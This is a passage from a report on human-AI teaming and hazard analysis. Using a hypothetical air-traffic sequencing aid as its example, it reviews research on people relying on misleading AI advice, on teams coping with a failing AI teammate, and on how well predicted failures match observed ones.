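That is a small increase, and some of it may not be reliance, because the formula counts any change in the estimate. A pathologist who ignored the AI's 40% but happened to answer 26% the second time would still score 0.3. Hurried estimates probably vary more between attempts, so a countdown could raise the score without increasing reliance. A comparison group that did the task twice without the AI would have shown the size of this effect.

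One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often a participant who had been on the correct side of that line when working alone ended up on the wrong side after a wrong AI prediction. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. Half of those cases came with the countdown, so the deadline didn't make people accept wrong advice more often. The average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but there were only 19 cases on each side and the errors varied widely, so chance could easily explain the gap.

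The AI still helped on average, cutting the typical error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a designer who looked only at the average error would miss that when participants followed the AI across the 25% line, they moved to the wrong side 38 times and to the right side only 29 times.

Other experiments on time pressure have found opposite effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008) as finding that people depend more on automation under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) as finding that they depend less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI support for emergency medicine, describes earlier work in which people were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time.

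One possible reason is the order in which people make their own decision and see the AI's advice. A person who has already decided needs time to change her mind, whereas a person who sees the AI's answer first can save time by accepting it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared the two orders. Under pressure, participants responded significantly faster when the recommendation came before their own decision than when it came after, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports that their accuracy was similar. But overreliance on advice that came afterwards rose slightly under pressure, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The researchers suspect that this result depended on how much time pressure participants were actually under in each phase.

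ISA puts its order on the strips before the controller has worked out her own, so an analyst could easily have asked, "What if she has ten seconds and no order of her own in mind?" Answering that question requires measurement, because even the direction of the effect differs between experiments.

In the same 2023 paper, participants who had worked under time pressure performed much the same later in the study, even when the pressure was gone. So if the ISA team measures a busy session in the morning and a quiet one in the afternoon, the quiet session may not show how controllers behave on a quiet day.

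In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and they made this distinction best when they saw only its prediction. Explanations increased reliance, but largely on trials where the prediction was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down considerably. ISA's messages are much shorter, but the result suggests another what-if question, which is whether a true reason would make the controller less likely to check the rest of the advice. For example, "BAW412 approaching too fast" may be true while ISA's new order is still wrong because its estimate of how soon KLM can leave is wrong.

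### When the advice misleads

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, of Ohio State University, studied wrong advice in an experiment with far more participants. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary on their paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

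The participants used four versions of an early-warning display. One had no AI, one gave the patient's percentage chance of needing emergency care, one marked the relevant data on the patient's chart, and one did both. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) notes that every version showed the vital signs and laboratory results, so nobody depended entirely on the AI's percentage.

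When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120% worse. The decline can exceed 100% because the researchers measured how well people told emergency patients apart from others. In an invented example, nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of four points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points, and a 100% decline closes it. A 120% decline reverses it, so the nurses are more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

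The marks on the chart didn't protect people from wrong predictions. On their own, they had an effect similar to the percentage's but weaker, and adding them to the percentage made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University, this was true even when the marked data didn't support the prediction. Rayo blames the solid red bar that displayed the percentage, which overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

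AI Frontiers reports that nurses without AI easily handled cases the algorithm struggled with, but the same nurses misjudged such cases when they came with a misleading prediction. The experiment revealed a problem that a what-if discussion might have missed. If an analyst had asked beforehand, "What if the AI rates a patient as low risk while the chart shows her getting worse?", the group might well have answered that the nurse would notice, since nurses did handle such cases without AI. The ISA group made a similar assumption in its HAZOP when it listed the controller as a safeguard against a speed change that ISA had missed.

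The size of the effect is less certain than one might expect from a study with 462 participants. The researchers could measure very precisely how people responded to these ten cases, but only some of the ten had a badly misleading prediction. A different set of patients or a less prominent bar might produce a much smaller fall.

### Testing the pair across easy and hard cases

*Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes their wider method, which evaluates people and machine together as the challenge increases. The testers first collect cases of rising difficulty, making sure that the AI does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. People then work through the cases with and without the AI, and the testers plot joint performance against the level of challenge. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that offers the method to industry,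 calls the result a joint performance graph. The graph's main use is to find brittleness, where performance collapses as the work gets harder.

A small test of this kind might look like this for ISA. The figures are invented and give the share of runs in which the controller settles on a safe, workable order.

| Traffic | Without ISA | ISA's order is right | ISA's order is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
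| Easy | 95% | 98% | 90% |
| Hard | 70% | 90% | 40% |

Suppose that 80% of decisions occur in easy traffic, where ISA is wrong 5% of the time, and 20% in hard traffic, where it is wrong 20% of the time. The controller's overall success rate rises from 90% without ISA to 94% with it, and a manager who saw only those two numbers would approve the system. But in hard traffic, when ISA's order is wrong, her success rate falls from 70% to 40%. These conditions apply to one decision in 25, and a mistake under them is the most likely to end in a go-around.

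The nursing results show that an AI can help on average even if it gives bad predictions more often than any hospital would knowingly accept. If good predictions made people 60% better and bad ones made them 110% worse, the average effect would remain positive until more than a third of the predictions were bad.

However, it is hard to rate difficulty on a single scale, because a case can be hard for one partner and easy for the other. The nursing algorithm did badly on cases that people found easy. With ISA, an unusual wind might make the arrival estimate wrong while the controller sees at once that BAW is late. The testers could measure difficulty for the controller by the success rate without ISA, and score ISA's order separately, roughly as in the table.

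According to both descriptions of the method, it also helps to predict performance beyond the cases tested. That is reasonable if performance declines steadily, because testers can extrapolate from the trend. It is much less convincing if performance collapses suddenly, because the collapse may begin just past the hardest case tested. For example, testers who find that controllers cope well with three, four and five aircraft can't conclude that they would cope with nine.

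### When the AI teammate fails

ISA gives advice, and the controller decides. In a series of experiments at Arizona State University, the AI had a job of its own, so its failures could stop the whole team. Three teammates flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator planned the route, the pilot set altitude and speed, and the photographer worked the camera. Each had information the others needed, and they communicated only by text.

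*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises three of these experiments. In the first, all 20 teams had a human participant as pilot, but in half of them the researchers told the other two members that the pilot was artificial. The second compared teams whose pilot was an ordinary participant, a computer model with limited communication, or a trained researcher.

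Teams that believed their pilot was artificial coordinated very rigidly, repeating the same patterns of messages, while the all-human teams were less stable. Teams with the trained researcher fell between the two and performed best. In the first experiment the "artificial" pilot was a person, so software limits can't explain the rigidity there. Believing they had an AI teammate seems to have been enough to make people more passive. Few analysts would think to put this in a scenario, since nothing has failed, but they could ask, "What if the controller stops volunteering information because she thinks ISA can't use it?"

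The third experiment added the failures. A researcher played the AI pilot from a script so that each failure came at a planned moment. Twenty-two teams of two participants flew ten 40-minute missions with this pilot, in two sessions at least a week apart. From the second mission on, a display failed at one target and the pilot failed at another. For example, the photographer might lose the flight data and have to ask the pilot for it, or the pilot might leave a target before the photographer had finished, so that a teammate had to notice and send it back. The researchers also staged a cyber-attack.

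Teams whose coordination was neither rigid nor unstable coped better with all three kinds of failure. The eight best teams volunteered about 1.2 pieces of information a minute in normal flight, 1.6 when a display failed and 2.0 when the AI pilot failed. The rates for the seven weakest teams were 0.9, 1.4 and 1.5, so they also communicated more when something failed, but they responded to a failing AI much as they did to a failing display.

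Part of this pattern follows from the experiment's design, because the researchers ranked the teams partly by how many failures they overcame, and a team could overcome a failure only by communicating. A HAZOP team could have listed most of these failures beforehand by applying guidewords to each step, such as "early" for a pilot that leaves too soon. The experiment added evidence of how strong and weak teams respond differently, which gives designers something to train for.

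It also suggests a problem for ISA in the low-fuel emergency. The controller would naturally pass on what the pilot told her, but ISA has no radio, and the published design only lets her change the order. Her fellow controllers can still use the information, so the procedure should at least tell her to share it with them. The designers could also let her mark an aircraft as an emergency on its strip.

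*Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of drone task and found that low-performing teams trusted the artificial pilot less than other teams did, and that trust declined over time. Low trust may have made those teams perform badly, or they may have lost trust because things kept going wrong. A decline in trust isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people ought to trust an unreliable pilot less.

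A recent review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, similarly reports that human-AI teams score lower on coordinated awareness of a situation, especially during unexpected events, and struggle to reorganise when they meet a new problem. But its evidence on this point comes from research on remotely piloted aircraft, so it adds little independent support.

### From students to working controllers

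Most participants in the nursing and drone experiments were students, whereas a tower controller has years of practice at deciding quickly. A seven-second decision that overwhelms a student may be routine for a controller. Experiments with students therefore probably exaggerate how much a deadline harms a professional's own judgement.

It is less clear that experience protects people from bad advice. Among the pathology staff, Rosbach and colleagues found that each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a reliance score about 0.06 lower. The countdown had raised the score by about the same amount. Morey, Rayo and Woods write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The two claims are compatible, because a veteran who discounts all advice equally follows fewer suggestions,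 right or wrong, without being any better at spotting the AI's errors.

The nursing study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show whether they resisted misleading predictions better than the students did. But unlike participants in most student experiments, its students were training for the job in question, and many of them will use a display like this at work. Psychology students sequencing aircraft would be much less representative of air traffic controllers.

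Short tasks also leave out consequences. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a high-stakes group and a low-stakes group made diagnoses with and without AI support. Both were faster with it, but the high-stakes group took significantly longer over the AI-supported diagnoses than the low-stakes group, although both reported similar trust in the AI. If controllers behave the same way, they will check ISA's order more carefully than people in a laboratory would and use more of the time margin. An extra five seconds on the check would reduce the attentive controller's margin from 18 seconds to 13.

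The drone teams met failures in nine missions out of ten, so they soon had good reason to watch the pilot. A professional controller who had long found ISA reliable would have no such reason, which may put her at a disadvantage. These experiments can't show whether her greater skill would make up for that.

Designers can therefore take the nursing result, with some confidence, as a warning that a person who judges well alone may judge badly after misleading advice, but they shouldn't expect the same percentages. Even the direction of a deadline's effect is unsettled, so designers need to run their own trial to measure it.

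If that trial includes a wrong order from ISA, the team should also have other controllers handle the same traffic without ISA. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether ISA misled the controllers or they would have chosen the wrong order anyway.

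## How well predicted failures match observed ones

After the ISA trials, the designers have a list of failures that the analysts predicted and a list of those that happened in the simulator. Researchers have published few comparisons of such lists.

### Scoring a list

Suppose that the analysts listed 30 failures and that the trials showed 20, of which 12 were on the list. These numbers are invented.

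| | Seen in the trials | Not seen in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| **On the list** | 12 | 18 |
| **Not on the list** | 8 | Unknown |

The analysts predicted 12 of the 20 observed failures (60%). They also made 18 predictions that did not come true.

Researchers usually call those 18 predictions "false alarms", which is misleading when there are few trials. A failure that happens in one run out of 50 has only a 28% chance of appearing in 16 runs, compared with 87% in 100 runs. Some of the 18 may also have had no chance to occur, because a failure that needs a storm won't appear in trials with fine weather. The designers should count one of these predictions against the analysts only if the conditions for the failure arose.

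A prediction can also lower the score when designers act on it. If the analysts predict that controllers will miss a change once the strip stops blinking, the designers may keep the magenta box on the strip until the controller acknowledges the change. The failure then doesn't occur in the trial, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. A fair comparison has to use the version of ISA that the analysts examined.

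Some researchers combine all four cells into one score, but nobody can count the fourth, the failures that the analysts rightly left out. The analysts listed 18 failures that never occurred. If 50 failures were conceivable and 30 of them never occurred, the analysts listed 60% of those 30. That equals their hit rate, so they did no better than picking at random. If 200 were conceivable and 180 never occurred, they listed only 10% of those 180 and look very good. The list and the trials are the same in both cases, so a reader should look for the raw counts behind any single score.

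### Vending machines and cockpits

In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber asked students to predict the mistakes people make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. All three groups of 36 had a two-hour lecture and video on human error. One group then simply wrote down the errors it expected. The other two received a chart of the steps and another hour of training in a structured method.

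With SHERPA, the analyst takes each step in turn and picks the plausible errors from a standard set, much as a HAZOP team uses guidewords. With TAFEI, the analyst maps the person's actions onto the machine's states and looks for moves that the machine allows but that don't lead to the chocolate.

Stanton and Baber compared the predictions with 75 purchases by people who didn't know anyone was watching. These purchases contained nine types of error. Both structured groups predicted more of these than the unstructured group did. The SHERPA group had the most hits, but also more false alarms than the TAFEI group. Stanton and Baber think that novices would rather predict too many errors than miss some, and they worry that too many false alarms could ruin a method's credibility.

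The result supports working through the steps in order, but some of the advantage may have come from the chart and the extra hour of training, which the unstructured group did not have.

Baber and Stanton had earlier compared experts' predictions of errors at London Underground ticket machines with more than 300 observed transactions. Observers saw nine of the 12 error types predicted with SHERPA and all ten predicted with TAFEI. Prediction also took far less time than observation. Only two analysts took part, so the difference in results may reflect the analysts as much as the methods.

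The observers at the ticket machines saw 90% of the error types within 20 transactions and nothing new after 75. That is probably enough for a ticket machine, but an error that occurs once in 1,000 transactions has only a 7% chance of appearing in 75 transactions and a 26% chance in 300. The observations therefore covered frequent errors much better than rare ones, which matter most in a tower.

*Error analysis of ticket vending machines* tested whether predictions of user errors stay accurate over time. Researchers briefly inspected three machines at London stations, predicted the errors, and then watched people use the machines in two periods five years apart. They reported that the predicted categories of error accounted for most of the differences between machines and between periods, although some errors fitted none of the categories.

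In a study of pilots, Stanton compared four methods for predicting the errors that a design leads people to make, and a method called HET was the most accurate. Pooling predictions from several analysts and methods did better than the other three methods, but not better than HET alone. Stanton still recommends using several methods and several analysts. That advice makes sense mainly when a team doesn't know in advance which method will do best, as is usual with a new system.

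### Nuclear control rooms

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely operators are to fail at a particular action. The International HRA Empirical Study used trained crews and serious accident scenarios, a more complex setting than one person pressing a few buttons on a vending machine.

In late 2006, 14 crews of three licensed operators each worked through two simulated accidents in a nuclear control-room simulator run by the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In one, a steam generator tube ruptured, and in the other, the steam generators lost all their feedwater. Each accident had a base version with fairly favourable conditions and a more complex one. Analysts used different human reliability analysis (HRA) methods to predict how the crews would do. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the comparison of predicted and observed performance covered nine actions in the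 tube rupture and four in the loss of feedwater. The NRC's final report uses the comparisons to describe the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

Pairing an easy and a hard version of the same accident is also a good way to test what-if analysis. An analyst who expects the same result in both has not noticed what makes the second one hard. For ISA, the designers could ask analysts to rank the lost connection by difficulty when it happens on a quiet morning, during a phone call, and just after a go-around. They could then check whether controllers find the three cases difficult in the predicted order.

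The study was less suited to testing exact probabilities. Suppose one analyst predicts that a crew will fail at an action once in 1,000 attempts and another predicts once in ten. Even if the second analyst is right, there is a 23% chance that all 14 crews will succeed, so seeing no failures does little to show which prediction is better. Most methods were also used by only one team of analysts, so it is hard to tell whether good predictions came from the method or the team. A later study in the United States examined differences between teams more closely.

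The organisers also chose the actions in advance, so the analysts had to judge how hard a known situation would be, which is a different skill from thinking of the situation. A team could judge difficulty well and still leave the low-fuel emergency off its list.

### Two workshops on one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tested which failures analysts think of. They ran two workshops on the same day about a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One workshop used SWIFT for two hours, and the other used HFMEA, a version of failure mode and effects analysis for healthcare, for six. Each had a different group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both workshops had the same facilitators and used the same chart of the work.

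| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other group | 33 | 42 |

The groups also disagreed about the worst risks. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. Participants' confidence is therefore poor evidence that a list is complete.

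Changing the people on a team may affect which failures are found as much as changing the method does. The two hospital teams in Shebl and colleagues' study used the same method, yet only 34% of each team's failures appeared on both lists. In Potts and colleagues' study, which compared SWIFT with HFMEA, the overlap was 32% of one list and 37% of the other, counting partial matches as half. The comparison between the studies is rough because their subjects and matching rules differed.

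What counts as a match is uncertain. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, they agreed only moderately, and they then added a category for partial matches. Any hit rate depends on such decisions. For example, "The controller misses a change" could match almost every ISA failure involving the strips, or only one of them.

Potts and colleagues used the overlap between the two lists to estimate that there were about 190 risks in all. Together the lists contain about 110 different risks, so by this estimate the two workshops found a little under 60% of the total, and either one alone would have found between 30 and 40%. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 49 of which used a single method and so could not show how much a second would add.

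Even 190 is probably too low, because Potts and colleagues found gaps in both lists when they compared them with investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board. In the investigations and interviews, communication with other services, especially family doctors, emerged as a main source of danger, but it was almost entirely absent from both workshops. Neither list mentioned needle safety or the possibility that a patient's paper and electronic records might disagree. The HFMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment, but the facilitators set it aside because it didn't fit the structure, and it never reached the final list.

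Both groups worked from a chart that covered only the tasks under the service's own control. Risks outside that chart had little chance of appearing on either list, so the overlap between the lists could not be used to estimate how many there were. Similarly, if an ISA team's nominal scenario left out the approach controller, two groups could agree almost perfectly and still miss every failure that starts with her.

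### Why a reader doesn't notice the gaps

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people notice omissions from a list of possible failures. They showed students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start, and asked what share of failures each branch caused. The last branch was "all other problems". Some students saw the whole tree, while others saw one without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, such as vandalism.

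As in the experiment with hospitality managers, the missing causes belonged under "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the car experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Group | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with branches missing | What "other" should have been |
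|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Mechanics | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students. But there were only 29 mechanics, and they still overlooked more than half of what was gone. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

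If designers show a controller 60 ISA scenarios and ask whether anything is missing, they learn very little when she says no. Her answer may even make them more confident, since a list with gaps can make the whole system look safer.

A better test would be for the tower to withhold 20 past incident reports from the analysts, choosing incidents that could still happen with ISA in use. Once the list of predicted failures is finished, someone who didn't work on it checks how many of the 20 it covers. If it covers 13, the hit rate is 65%, and the seven it missed show where to look next. This can't test for failures that only ISA could cause, but it gives the designers a hit rate before anyone depends on the system.

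### What people say and what they do

Many what-if scenarios depend on a prediction about a person, such as "she would send BAW around", and the people who make these predictions tend to be too sure of them. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the engineers' errors were independent, all seven would miss once in 128 attempts. However, the engineers were all judging the same embankment, so they may have shared one mistake.

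To test predictions about people, researchers need to write down the expected behaviour before they observe it. *Validating Operator Event Sequence Diagrams* did this for drivers taking back control from an automated car. Specialists drew a diagram of what drivers would do, and two studies compared it with what drivers did in simulators. The two matched closely, with a typical correlation above 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

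Researchers later repeated the comparison with 16 drivers on a British motorway. Each driver took back control three times, and the diagram predicted 15 actions each time. Most drivers performed nearly all of them. The most common unpredicted action was placing their thumbs over the control buttons early, which was harmless. In one handover, a driver took control before the car had finished asking its questions.

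These results show that a good diagram can describe the normal case accurately. However, the car told drivers what to do at nearly every stage and let them take their time, and an experimenter in the back seat operated part of the supposed automation. Because nothing was meant to fail, the studies don't show whether the same specialists could have predicted what drivers would do if the car gave a wrong instruction.

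No published study appears to have compared a list of what-if scenarios for a human-AI team with the failures that later occurred, so studies of other systems are the closest substitute. Their hit rates may well be too optimistic for ISA, because the students who predicted vending-machine errors had all used the machine, whereas ISA's analysts have to imagine the system they are assessing.

None of these studies asked people what they would do and then put the same people in the situation. There are good reasons to expect predicted and actual behavior to differ. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS at once, but three crews did not. In the taxiing trials, most pilots said they would like to receive clearances in the air if they came early enough, yet nearly every crew that received them in the air failed to notice the incorrect one.

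The ISA team could measure the gap directly. Some weeks before the trial, an interviewer asks each controller what she would do in 20 situations, one of which involves an outdated strip. The other 19 make it harder to guess which event is coming. Suppose that 14 of 16 controllers say they would notice the outdated strip within 50 seconds, and nine of them do so in the trial. The designers then know that the table discussion was too optimistic, and roughly by how much. They should also run the event with a few controllers who had no interview, in case the question made the others more alert.

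### Is a longer list better?

People often compare methods by counting the scenarios each one produces. Potts and colleagues partly do this when they judge SWIFT less effective than HFMEA, because the HFMEA group identified more risks and more serious ones. But the HFMEA group found only 11 more risks in three times as long, although its workshop also had to rate them. The count also depends on how finely a group divides the risks. The SWIFT group listed one risk that a patient is unaware of an invitation, while the HFMEA group listed two, one for each way of sending it. An ISA team could similarly double its total by writing a separate scenario for each airline.

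Long lists also have drawbacks. If the analysts add 60 scenarios and each takes ten minutes to discuss, a group of four spends ten hours on them, or 40 person-hours. If most of the scenarios seem far-fetched, the group may stop reading closely before it reaches the one that matters.

A high number of false alarms shouldn't count heavily against a method in aviation, because one severe case can justify the time spent on all the others. If 59 of the extra scenarios never occur but the sixtieth is a way for two aircraft to collide on the runway, the forty hours are well spent. But the team still has to recognise that scenario among the other 59. A long list is valuable if the team can sort it quickly and reliably spot the severe cases.

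Teams may be able to rank the risks they predict. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* describes a SWIFT study that identified 102 risks. According to the review, the top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the estimated total risk, so a team with little time could reasonably start with those 20. The estimate came from people's judgements, though, and could include only the risks they had thought of, so a severe risk that nobody listed would not reduce the 75%.

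It is fairer to compare methods by how many severe failures each one catches and how many hours it takes. If one method lists 40 scenarios and catches four of five severe failures, while another lists 100 and catches three, the shorter list is better. But with only five severe failures, a difference of one could easily be luck.

### After the system enters service

Once ISA is in use, the tower's incident and near-miss reports provide a test that no simulator can. Every few months, someone should check each new report against the scenario list, including the rejected scenarios. If a report matches a scenario, they should also compare the controller's actual response with the one predicted in the record, because the two may differ. The examples below are invented.

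| Event in the log | On the list? | What it suggests about the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The connection dropped and the controller noticed only when a pilot asked about the order | Yes, pursued | The prediction was right, but the remedy was too weak |
| ISA gave no reason for a correct change, and the controller rejected it during a busy spell | Yes, rejected | The team rated the consequence too low |
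| The controller clicked the wrong strip and ISA adapted to it | No | Nobody applied the guidewords to what she tells ISA |
| ISA gave a departure the gap while a vehicle was inspecting the runway | No | The nominal scenario included only aircraft |
| Controllers began using ISA's order to plan handovers, and one plan was out of date | No | The work changed after the analysis |

The last three are all misses, but they need different fixes. For the wrong click, the team has to go back over a step it already had. For the inspection vehicle, it has to widen the description, as the anticoagulation service needed to do. Nobody used ISA for handover plans when the team wrote the original analysis, so that miss doesn't show that the analysis was careless.

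The team should count kinds of event as well as individual events. In Shebl and colleagues' study, most of the incidents that both hospital teams missed were omitted doses, so adding that one item to the list would have raised the hit rate from 59% to 91%.

A log also has gaps, because people report only what they notice and think worth reporting. If the strips are out of date for half a minute and BAW happens to slow down, the problem may go unnoticed. ISA could fill some of these gaps by automatically recording every lost connection and every order that a controller changed. Someone could then ask the controller what happened in a sample of these cases, ideally on the same day.

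If a listed failure has not appeared in 10,000 landings, and the log would certainly have recorded it, it could still happen as often as once in about 3,300 landings (at 95% confidence). At an airport with 100,000 landings a year, that would be about 30 times a year, so the team should keep the scenario on the list.

An unlisted event is usually one of several similar events. If ISA missed an inspection vehicle because the vehicle had no strip, it would also miss a snowplough, a fire engine or a tug pulling an empty aircraft across the runway. The team can add all three to the list before any of them appears in the log.
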